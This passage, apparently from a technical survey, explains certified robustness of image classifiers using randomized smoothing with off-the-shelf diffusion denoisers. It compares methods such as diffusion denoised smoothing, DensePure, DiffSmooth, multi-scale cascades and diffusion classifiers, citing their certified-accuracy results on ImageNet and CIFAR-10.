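In the code Microsoft released for the test, the program adds noise to each copy of the picture, clips the colour values to the permitted range, runs the denoiser, saves the result as an image file and sends it to the service. Every step after the noise counts as part of the base classifier, so the clipping and the rounding in the file do not affect the guarantee. The services return several tags for a picture, but the program counts only the first, and it treats an empty reply as a vote for a class called "None". According to the accompanying instructions, *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the program uses 20 further copies to pick the candidate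 class, then measures that class's share of the votes from the 100 copies.

So few copies can certify only small radii. Microsoft's script sets the failure probability α to 0.001 by default, and the example commands leave it unchanged. At that α, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of 1.50σ, which is 0.375 here. A 90-to-10 vote certifies only about 0.19, and the program abstains if the candidate gets fewer than 66 votes. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a radius of 0.375 covers a change of up to 95 levels in a single colour value, or about a quarter of a level in every value at once.

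Unlike certified accuracy on ImageNet, the experiment's results mainly measure how stable the services' answers are under noise and denoising, not whether those answers are correct. The services use their own tags, so the program first sends the clean image and treats the service's answer as correct. If a service tags a photograph of an elephant "grass", and "grass" also wins the vote over the noisy copies, the image counts as a success. A switch from "elephant" to "animal" counts as a changed label, although both tags are right.

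Within these limits, the denoised versions of all four public services produced certified predictions, whereas smoothing a service without a denoiser gave poor predictions and trivial guarantees. However, a provider can change its model without notice, and certificates computed from the old model's answers would then no longer apply.

The number of queries was the main constraint here too. At 120 noisy copies per image, certifying 100 images takes 12,000 queries to each service, and the program stores every reply so that later analyses can reuse it. Using the 100,000 copies that are standard elsewhere would raise the largest possible radius from 0.375 to about 0.95, but would require ten million queries per service.

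## Why do diffusion models make good denoisers for certification?

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Meanwhile, researchers in image generation were training diffusion models, large networks that remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. Carlini and colleagues put two of these models, unchanged, in front of released classifiers. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing and say that it "requires no new technical ideas". On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, it raised the certified accuracy of denoised smoothing from 33% to 71.1%.

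### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. The models discussed here build on a training procedure set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The procedure repeats four steps.

1. Take a training image x, with its colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1.
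2. Pick a timestep t at random, for example between 1 and 1,000.
3. Shrink the image and add noise: x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.
4. Let the network predict ε from x_t and t, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error.

The constant α_t follows a fixed schedule, falling from almost 1 at the first timestep, where x_t is nearly the original image, to almost 0 at the last, where x_t is nearly pure noise. The literature also uses α for the failure probability of a certificate, which is unrelated.

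A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, removing it and undoing the shrinking gives

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the error in x̂ is the error in the predicted noise multiplied by √((1 − α_t)/α_t). At any single noise level, minimising the squared error of the noise is therefore the same as minimising the squared error of the image. Salman and colleagues tried two objectives, and the squared error of the image was the simpler and less successful one. Any advantage of diffusion models must come from something other than this objective, such as the network or the range of noise it learns to remove.

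### Matching the noise levels

Randomized smoothing adds noise of level σ to the image without shrinking it. Multiplying the noisy image by √α_t shrinks the image part as the diffusion model expects, and gives the noise a standard deviation of √α_t · σ. The model expects √(1 − α_t). Setting these equal and squaring gives

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Each σ thus corresponds to one value of the schedule constant, α_t = 1/(1 + σ²), and so to one timestep. To get one vote, the program adds the noise, looks up the timestep, multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the diffusion model once to obtain x̂, and passes x̂ to the classifier. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise and computes the certificate from the votes as before. Timesteps are whole numbers, so the program rounds to the nearest one. Rounding may make the denoising worse, but the certificate stays valid.

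Smoothing papers also measure colour on a scale from 0 to 1, while the diffusion model uses −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. Noise of 0.25 on the first scale is therefore 0.5 on the model's scale. Carlini and colleagues halve a radius computed on the model's scale before reporting it, so 1.0 becomes 0.5.

The σ values in their results are already on the ordinary scale. At σ = 0.25, they certify 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75. If that σ were on the model's scale, 100,000 samples could not certify any radius above about 0.48.

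For σ = 0.25, the formula needs the model-scale value of 0.5, which gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model comes from *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, in which Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) found that the earlier schedule turned small images into noise too quickly and replaced it with one based on a cosine curve. With their 4,000 timesteps, α_t reaches 0.8 at about t = 1,159, compared with about t = 145 on the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues.

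| σ, 0 to 1 scale | σ, −1 to 1 scale | α_t | Timestep out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1,159 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1,984 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2,810 |

As an example of the first row, suppose a colour value is 0.70 on the ordinary scale, or 0.40 on the model's. Adding noise of 0.30 on the model's scale raises it to 0.70, and multiplying by √0.8 gives 0.626. The true ε is 0.30/0.5, or 0.6. If the model predicts 0.5, the denoised value is (0.626 − 0.447 × 0.5)/0.894, or about 0.45, close to the original 0.40. If the correct class has 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, on the model's scale and 0.58 on the ordinary one.

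### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-Large, the 305-million-parameter classifier mentioned earlier. The diffusion model takes no class label as input, so it works from the noisy image alone. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. For CIFAR-10, they combined a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with an 87-million-parameter vision transformer. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and labels 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They certified the whole test set, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

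The first table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified at each radius. "Purpose-trained" means the best result the paper lists for an earlier classifier trained specially for smoothing, and that classifier differs from column to column.

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Noise level σ used | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
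| Best purpose-trained | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |

The gain over purpose-trained classifiers is 14 points at a radius of 0.5 and about 10 at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues say their system is ahead up to a radius of 2.0, but their table shows DRT, a method for training ensembles of networks, slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Those two gaps are within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images, but DRT's ten-point lead at 3.0 exceeds it.

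The number of samples may explain part of the shortfall at radius 3.0. Certifying that radius at σ = 1.0 requires a lower bound of 99.87% on the top-class probability. With 10,000 copies of an image, that bound can be reached only if at most three are assigned to another class. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 could be, which is more than three times the share.

Results on CIFAR-10 were closer, and purpose-trained classifiers caught up at a smaller radius.

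| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Best purpose-trained, with extra data | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Best purpose-trained, CIFAR-10 only | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |

The pretrained system was ahead at a radius of 0.25, about level at 0.5, and at least seven points behind at the two larger radii. On both datasets, it did far better than the 2020 denoised smoothing method at every radius with available figures.

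The choice of σ matters as much here as it did for Cohen and colleagues. At σ = 1.0, the ImageNet system certifies 50.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 71.1% at σ = 0.25. Carlini and colleagues used three noise levels to compare their results with earlier work, but could have used others by choosing a different timestep.

### Why training on many noise levels helps

A year before this result, Lee tried the same idea with a model closely related to diffusion models in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (2021). Lee trained one network on 20 noise levels from 0.05 to 1.0 and put it in front of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues had used the same classifier architectures, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the denoiser.

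On ImageNet, Lee certified 41% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 24% at 1.0. Salman and colleagues had certified 33% and 14% at the same radii, even though they trained their denoisers with access to the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about equally well up to a radius of 1.0, and Lee's was worse beyond that. Carlini and colleagues think the gains were modest because the diffusion models of the time were not good enough. Lee also found that stronger classifiers certified more images with the same denoiser, which makes sense because the denoiser isn't fitted to any one classifier.

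Carlini and colleagues trained seven new diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a different range of noise levels, to find out what the diffusion training itself contributed. A model trained on a single noise level is an ordinary denoiser. They added noise to test images, denoised them in one step and measured how often the vision transformer labelled them correctly. The table shows the results in per cent. Random guessing would score 10%.

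| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

Denoisers trained on a single noise level were, unsurprisingly, almost useless at other levels. They were also worse at their own level than denoisers trained on several. At σ = 0.5, the model trained only on that level reached 60.1%, while the model with standard diffusion training reached 72.3%. Adding just two other levels produced most of the gain.

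It is less clear why learning to remove other amounts of noise should help with this one, and Carlini and colleagues call the result surprising. Lee, who had seen the same effect on a smaller scale, suggests that heavy noise spreads the training examples into regions where natural images are rare, so the network learns to handle unusual inputs. The benefit seems to have a limit, since extending the range of noise beyond 1.0 slightly reduced accuracy at σ = 1.0.

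### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Diffusion denoised smoothing stops after the first estimate and uses that as the denoised image.

That estimate is blurred because, like any denoiser trained on squared error, the model aims for the average of the possible clean images. Lee includes a proof that, for a noisy image y, this average equals

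y + σ² · ∇log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images and ∇log p_σ(y), called the score, points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. The best single step thus moves a noisy image towards where such images are more common. Ho and colleagues showed that training a network to predict noise amounts to estimating this score at many noise levels.

A toy example shows how one-step and multi-step denoising differ. Suppose every clean image is a single number, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 has produced 0.6. The probability that the original was 1 is then about 60%. An ideal one-step denoiser returns the average, 0.6, which is not a possible clean image but preserves the evidence for both options. An ideal random multi-step denoiser returns exactly 1 in about 60% of runs and exactly 0 in the rest, so the classifier receives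 no information about how uncertain the original value was.

Carlini and colleagues report something similar in real images. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, one-step denoising gave blurred but mostly faithful pictures. The full process gave sharper, more realistic pictures with invented details, some of which turned the subject into something else. Standard classifiers were more accurate on the blurred versions. They argue that the noisy image already contains all the available information about the original, so adding fresh noise can only destroy information. The full process also shifts part of the classification to the denoiser, because the details it adds can determine which object appears in the image.

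A later comparison is less clear-cut. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, tested the same diffusion model and classifier on 250 ImageNet images at higher noise. They compared one-step denoising with DensePure, which denoises in many steps, with or without a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy. The table gives the percentage of images whose correct class had a certified majority of the votes, even if only at a radius of zero.

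| Denoising | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Many steps | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| Many steps, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |

With so few images, a difference of four points is only ten images. Still, one step was at least as good as many at σ = 1.0, and many steps with a vote did better at the two higher levels. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that the fresh noise makes the output vary from run to run, and voting averages out some of this variation. But on a hard image with several plausible labels, voting can also strengthen a wrong label that is only slightly ahead. With five votes, the share of images whose most frequent label was correct fell from 58.0% to 55.2% at σ = 1.5. Shpilevskiy and colleagues also describe a trade-off between detail and fidelity, where a blurred dog can come out as a sharp cat, and this trade-off gets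 steeper with more noise.

Lost detail is probably at least as important as invented content in explaining Carlini and colleagues' weak results at large radii. They suggest that invented content also explains these results, because the denoiser may add features of the wrong class, but they used one-step denoising, which they say mostly blurs images. Hedayatnia and colleagues denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 images in one step and found that the denoised images differed more from the originals as σ grew, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of how different two images look to people.

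### A sharper image without fresh noise

The problem with the full process might be its randomness rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tested this with EDM, a deterministic sampler that Karras and colleagues published in 2022. EDM removes noise over 18 steps without adding any. In the toy case above, such a sampler would turn 0.6 into 1 every time, so the result would be both clean and the more likely of the two options.

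They compared it with one-step denoising on CIFAR-10, using the vision transformer and a 36-million-parameter Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. The figures are the percentages of denoised images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| σ | Wide-ResNet, one step | Wide-ResNet, EDM | Transformer, one step | Transformer, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| 0.50 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
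| 1.00 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 54.0 |

EDM was more accurate in every case, by as much as 18 points for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1.0. One-step denoising is therefore not the most accurate way to use a diffusion model, but it is a good default and takes much less compute. EDM runs the model 35 times for each noisy copy, and a certificate needs thousands of copies. Carlini and colleagues reported no certified accuracies for EDM, although the same procedure could produce them.

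### The role of extra training data

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 systems both used classifiers trained on larger image collections, unlike most of the purpose-trained classifiers in the comparison. Replacing the transformer with the Wide-ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, shows how much this mattered on that dataset. The diffusion model, also trained only on CIFAR-10, stayed the same.

| CIFAR-10, percentage certified | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
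|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, extra data | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 only | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Best purpose-trained, CIFAR-10 only | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |

Without extra data, the pretrained system no longer beat the best purpose-trained classifiers at any of these radii, although it came within half a point at 0.25. It kept most of its lead over earlier denoised smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 41% in 2020, 55.7% with a diffusion model and the Wide-ResNet, and 63.0% with the transformer. About two thirds of the improvement came without extra data. Most of that was due to the better denoiser, though the Wide-ResNet may also have been a stronger classifier than the ResNet-110 of 2020.

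The transformer is larger than the Wide-ResNet and differs in design, so the remaining seven points are not due to data alone. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to the transformer's greater tolerance of the changes left by noising and denoising. The EDM results support this. With one-step denoising at σ = 0.5, the transformer was 7.6 points more accurate than the Wide-ResNet, but with EDM's sharper images the difference was only 0.1 points. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised CIFAR-10 images also closed the gap, raising its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%.

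Extra data therefore seems to have helped mainly by compensating for imperfect denoising. Later work achieved higher certified accuracy without it. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports certified accuracies above 80% at a radius of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, using a single off-the-shelf diffusion model.

On ImageNet, the denoiser's contribution is harder to separate from the classifier's. Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with Lee's 41%, but they used a different denoiser and a far larger classifier trained on more data. The ablation with a classifier trained on the benchmark alone covered only CIFAR-10.

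## Can the same pretrained models be used better?

Diffusion denoised smoothing uses its pretrained models in the simplest way. It adds the same level of noise to every image, denoises each noisy copy once and takes one label for it from the classifier. Researchers have since varied each of these choices, used the diffusion model as the classifier too, or fine-tuned one of the two networks. With several of these changes, the method certifies many more images, but the largest gains require some training or far more passes through the diffusion model.

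### Denoising repeatedly and taking a vote

In the toy example above, an ideal random denoiser turned the value 0.6 into 1 in about 60% of runs and into 0 in the rest, so a single run is unreliable. If the denoiser runs 40 times, 1 wins a majority about 87% of the time. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to images, using the same diffusion models and classifiers as Carlini and colleagues. It ran the random denoising process 40 times on each noisy copy, with ten steps per run, and classified the 40 results. The most frequent label became that copy's single vote in the certificate.

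They also analysed when denoising returns an image of the right class. By Bayes' rule, an ideal denoising process that starts from a noisy image y returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where p(x) measures how common x is among natural images. The process therefore favours images that are both common and close to y. To get a clear-cut condition, Xiao and colleagues supposed that it always returns the single image with the highest density. Let x₀ be an image with the right label and x₁ one with a wrong label, a distance d apart. The process prefers x₀ as long as y has moved from x₀ towards x₁ by less than

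d/2 + (σ²/d) · log(p(x₀)/p(x₁)).

The boundary lies halfway between the two images if they are equally common, and closer to x₁ if x₀ is more common. Suppose the only clean values are 0 and 1, with 1 four times as common, and σ is 0.5. The boundary is then 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 from 1, so the process turns any input above 0.15 into 1.

The condition must hold against every image with a wrong label, but the process need not return x₀, because any image with the right label will do. The safe inputs therefore form a union of regions, one around each such image, and this union can be much larger than the region around x₀ alone. Classes gain most if their images are common and look unlike those of other classes. If a rare image resembles a common object of another class, the process may return an image of that object instead.

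This analysis explains why the method can work, but the certified radii still come from counting votes over noisy copies. The analysis doesn't provide them because nobody knows p(x) for photographs, a trained diffusion model only approximates the ideal process, and finding the largest safe radius within such a union is typically NP-hard.

On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, 67.0% at 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0, about 7 to 13 points more than Carlini and colleagues had published. Part of that gap does not come from the vote, because Xiao and colleagues got higher figures than the published ones when they ran the original method themselves (74.0%, 59.8% and 31.0%). Against that run, DensePure's gain averages about seven points over five radii. At a radius of 3.0, DensePure certified 25.8%, slightly more than the 23.4% of the best purpose-trained classifier in the earlier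 comparison.

On CIFAR-10, the two methods' published figures are almost equal at a radius of 0.25, and DensePure leads by about five points at 1.0. DensePure helped more when the classifier was a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, raising certified accuracy at 0.25 from 66% to 77%. This fits the results with the deterministic sampler EDM, whose sharper images also helped the Wide-ResNet more than the transformer.

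Using more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote. DensePure still uses only off-the-shelf models, but each noisy copy takes 400 passes through the diffusion model instead of one. A smaller vote may not be enough, since the five-vote version that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested was no better than one-step denoising at σ = 1.0.

### Adding noise back after denoising

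Denoising takes nearly all the time in diffusion denoised smoothing. For 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 553 seconds for one-step denoising and 11 seconds for classification with a ResNet-50. Repeating the classification therefore takes relatively little time, but a classifier gives the same output for the same image, so DiffSmooth adds fresh, usually weaker noise to the denoised image before each repeat. It classifies up to 21 of these noisy versions, averages the class scores, and uses the top class as one vote.

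DiffSmooth removes noise and then adds some back, which makes sense because its classifier is trained on noisy images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT-Large, the classifier in Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system, on noisy images for 30 epochs and tested it in three ways. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified at each radius. The first row repeats the published results for diffusion denoised smoothing.

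| BEiT-Large on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier with denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Noise-trained, no denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| Noise-trained with denoiser | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| Noise-trained with denoiser and added noise (DiffSmooth) | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

Putting the denoiser in front of the noise-trained classifier made the results worse, because the classifier no longer received the kind of image it had learned to label. Adding noise back corrected this. On ImageNet, BEiT-Large with noise training and no denoiser (second row) does about as well as the pretrained pipeline. Most of that pipeline's lead over earlier purpose-trained classifiers at small radii therefore seems to come from the size and training data of BEiT-Large rather than from the denoiser.

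DiffSmooth's gain does not depend on extra computation. With 2,000 noisy copies and five classifications of each, it makes the same 10,000 classifier passes as diffusion denoised smoothing and a fifth of the denoiser passes. It still certified 75.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 34.9% at 2.0. However, the smaller sample limits the radius DiffSmooth can certify to about 2.7σ, so it cannot certify a radius of 3.0 at the noise levels tested.

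DiffSmooth needs a classifier already trained on noise, so it isn't off-the-shelf in the usual sense. For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used released networks that Salman, Yang and colleagues had trained on noisy adversarial examples. With the best of these, DiffSmooth certified 43.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 32.1% for diffusion denoised smoothing.

### Choosing among noise levels

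Most results in this literature use the best of several noise levels for each radius. DiffSmooth has even more settings, with nine combinations of its two kinds of noise for BEiT-Large alone. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object that no single classifier achieves the results reported across all radii. A user would have to know in advance which noise level suits each image, and simply letting the noise level σ vary with the image can invalidate the certificate.

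One proposal is a cascade of smoothed classifiers with different noise levels, which can share one diffusion model because it can remove any level of noise. The cascade starts at the highest noise level and accepts the answer if one class gets more than half the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

The certificate has to rule out two kinds of failure. A perturbation could cost the accepted class its majority, or it could give a different class a majority at one of the noisier levels, where the cascade would then stop early. The certified radius is therefore

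R = min(σ_k Φ⁻¹(p), σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q)),

where p is the winning class's share at the accepted level σ_k, and q is the share of another class at a noisier level σ_j. The minimum covers all such classes and levels. In practice, confidence bounds replace the exact shares.

Suppose that at σ = 1.0, "wolf" gets 40% of the votes and "dog" 35%, and at σ = 0.5, "dog" gets 95%. The cascade returns "dog". On its own, the classifier at σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of 0.82. But a perturbation of 0.25 could give "wolf" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the cascade certifies only 0.25. If no class other than "dog" had more than 10% at σ = 1.0, the cascade would certify the full 0.82.

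Jeong and Shin tested the cascade on ImageNet with a vision transformer that was 85.2% accurate and 10,000 noisy copies per level. The table gives clean accuracy, then the percentage certified at each radius.

| System | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 only | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 only | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
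| Cascade of all three | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade with fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The cascade had more than twice the clean accuracy of the classifier at σ = 1.0 and could still certify large radii. At small radii, it did worse than a classifier with a well-chosen noise level. It certified 42.4% of images at radius 0.5, while the classifier at σ = 0.25 certified 61.4%. Its two-point lead at radius 2.0 is probably not due to the cascade, since with 10,000 copies only the classifier at σ = 1.0 can certify a radius that large.

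Moving to a lower noise level helps only when the noisier classifier has no majority. Most failures on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 were of this kind, as the classifier had no majority on 43.8% of images and gave a confident wrong answer on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the failures without a majority to 5.0% but increased confident errors to 14.5%, because the less noisy classifiers also made confident errors.

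Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model to be less consistent when it is wrong. If two noisy copies of a training image lead to the same wrong label, a penalty pushes one of them towards a different label. Used alone, this penalty cut confident errors to 11.4%. Adding a loss that rewards correct labels increased the average radius but raised confident errors to 16.8%.

The basic cascade needs no training. On CIFAR-10, cascades of classifiers trained separately on noisy images had clean accuracies of 57.6% and 70.7%, compared with 80.5% for the version with a shared diffusion model. Jeong and Shin think the separately trained classifiers disagree too often.

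### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Some diffusion models take a class label along with the noisy image. Their estimate of the clean image tends to be most accurate when the label is right, so the model can also serve as a classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, turned this idea into a certified defence. (This is the work mentioned above under its other title, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*.)

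Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label y for an image x:

P(y | x) = p(x | y) P(y) / Σ_c p(x | c) P(c).

If all classes are equally common, the factors P(y) and P(c) cancel, leaving only p(x | y), the probability density of the image given the label. Nobody can compute this exactly, but the theory behind diffusion training gives a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x | y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t · average of ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖².

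Here x_t is the image with noise of level t added, h(x_t, y) is the model's estimate of the clean image given the label y, w_t is a fixed weight and C is a constant. The classifier uses the lower bound in place of the logarithm, so it picks the label with the smallest weighted denoising error. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and their weighted errors are 2.0 and 3.0, the probability of "cat" is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻³), or 73%.

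A classifier of this kind already has a certificate without any vote. The denoising error is an average over Gaussian noise, so it cannot change abruptly as the image changes. Chen and colleagues derived a Lipschitz constant L for the class probabilities, which certifies a radius of

(p_A − p_B) / (2L).

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2L), which is 0.39 for the model's weights. In tests, the average certified radius was only 0.156. The bound assumes the leading probability falls, and the runner-up's rises, at the fastest possible rate all the way to the boundary. The same assumption limits the raw-probability bound of Salman, Yang and colleagues described earlier.

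Randomized smoothing avoids this limit, but it needs a base classifier that works on noisy images, and the formula above is for clean ones. Chen and colleagues derived versions for noisy images, called noised diffusion classifiers. The more successful version first denoises the noisy copy once without a label. It then adds more noise to the copy, and the model estimates the clean image again under each possible label. The copy's vote goes to the label whose estimates are closest to the unlabelled estimate.

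On CIFAR-10, this method certified 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. Chen and colleagues used no extra training data, yet these results are five to ten points higher than those of diffusion denoised smoothing with the transformer, which did. They are 11 to 15 points higher than those of the Wide-ResNet version, which used no extra data either. Chen and colleagues certified 512 images, so sampling error is around two points. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which puts their method at a disadvantage at larger radii.

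A simpler design, which denoises the image and passes it to an ordinary diffusion classifier, reached only 68.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. Much of the gain therefore comes from the adjustment for noisy images.

The method stays off-the-shelf if a suitable class-conditional diffusion model exists, but it takes a lot of computation. The best results use 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, which requires about 10,000 passes per noisy copy and 100 million per image. (The paper gives 1 billion per image, but its own formula gives 100 million.) With 100 noise levels, certified accuracy fell by 1.5 points at a radius of 0.25 and by 3.7 points at 0.75.

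ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so Chen and colleagues quickly discard unlikely classes and score only the rest in detail. They also use the same noise for every class, so that chance differences don't favour one label over another. They tested only 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet images because, they said, no class-conditional model was available at 256 × 256. The method certified 38.3% of these images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 30.7% for diffusion denoised smoothing with a small classifier and no extra data. Neither figure is comparable with results on full-sized images.

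### Retraining one of the networks slightly

Carlini and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a classifier on denoised images helps, and a later test by Jeong and Shin found that fine-tuning the denoiser instead helps about as much. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 50.6% without fine-tuning, 52.7% with a fine-tuned classifier, 53.3% with a fine-tuned denoiser and 53.5% with both. Since combining them added little, the two seem to fix largely the same problem, the mismatch between denoised and clean images.

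Hedayatnia and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and trace it to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. Random noise mostly produces mild errors, so ordinary fine-tuning seldom shows the classifier the worst ones. Their method searches for them during training:

1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result in one step.
2. Compute how the classifier's error depends on the noise, working backwards through both the classifier and the diffusion model.
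3. Change the noise slightly in the direction that increases the error.
4. Denoise again with the changed noise, and train the classifier to give the correct label.

This method changes only the noise added to an image, whereas ordinary adversarial training changes the image directly. The classifier therefore trains on mistakes that the denoiser actually makes. The denoiser, a diffusion model, stays fixed, and certification uses ordinary random noise.

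On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.2% for the pretrained classifier, 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.8% with this method. At 1.0, the figures were 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%. At 0.25, the method was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 68% to 74%, but the test used only 100 images, so the difference is six images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, purpose-trained classifiers had higher certified accuracy than the new method at radii of 0.25 to 0.75, but lower at 1.25.

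Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, took nearly the opposite approach. They argue that if the denoiser has turned a dog into something that looks like a cat, training the classifier to call it a dog makes the classifier worse. Their method, FT-CADIS, denoises several noisy copies of each training image and keeps only those that the classifier still labels correctly. If it labels none correctly, the method keeps the one with the highest score for the right class. It repeats this selection at every training step because the classifier gets better at recognising denoised images. A second loss adds adversarial perturbations, but only for images whose denoised copies were all labelled correctly.

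The weakness of this selection is that a classifier's mistake may mean that the denoiser has destroyed the object, or only that the image is hard, and Hedayatnia and colleagues seek out hard images. Jang and colleagues report that FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4% while updating about 1% of the classifier's parameters. But the 29.5% comes from a system without fine-tuning. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' small ImageNet test, with a different classifier, ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 39% at that radius. It is therefore unclear how much selecting images helps.

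Small updates may also make the denoiser unnecessary. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* fine-tunes a vision transformer on noisy images without changing its original weights. One of its methods, LoRA, adds a small correction to the attention layers, with 81,000 trainable parameters in a network of 86.6 million. On ImageNet, a diffusion denoiser still does better, by about ten points in the paper's main table.

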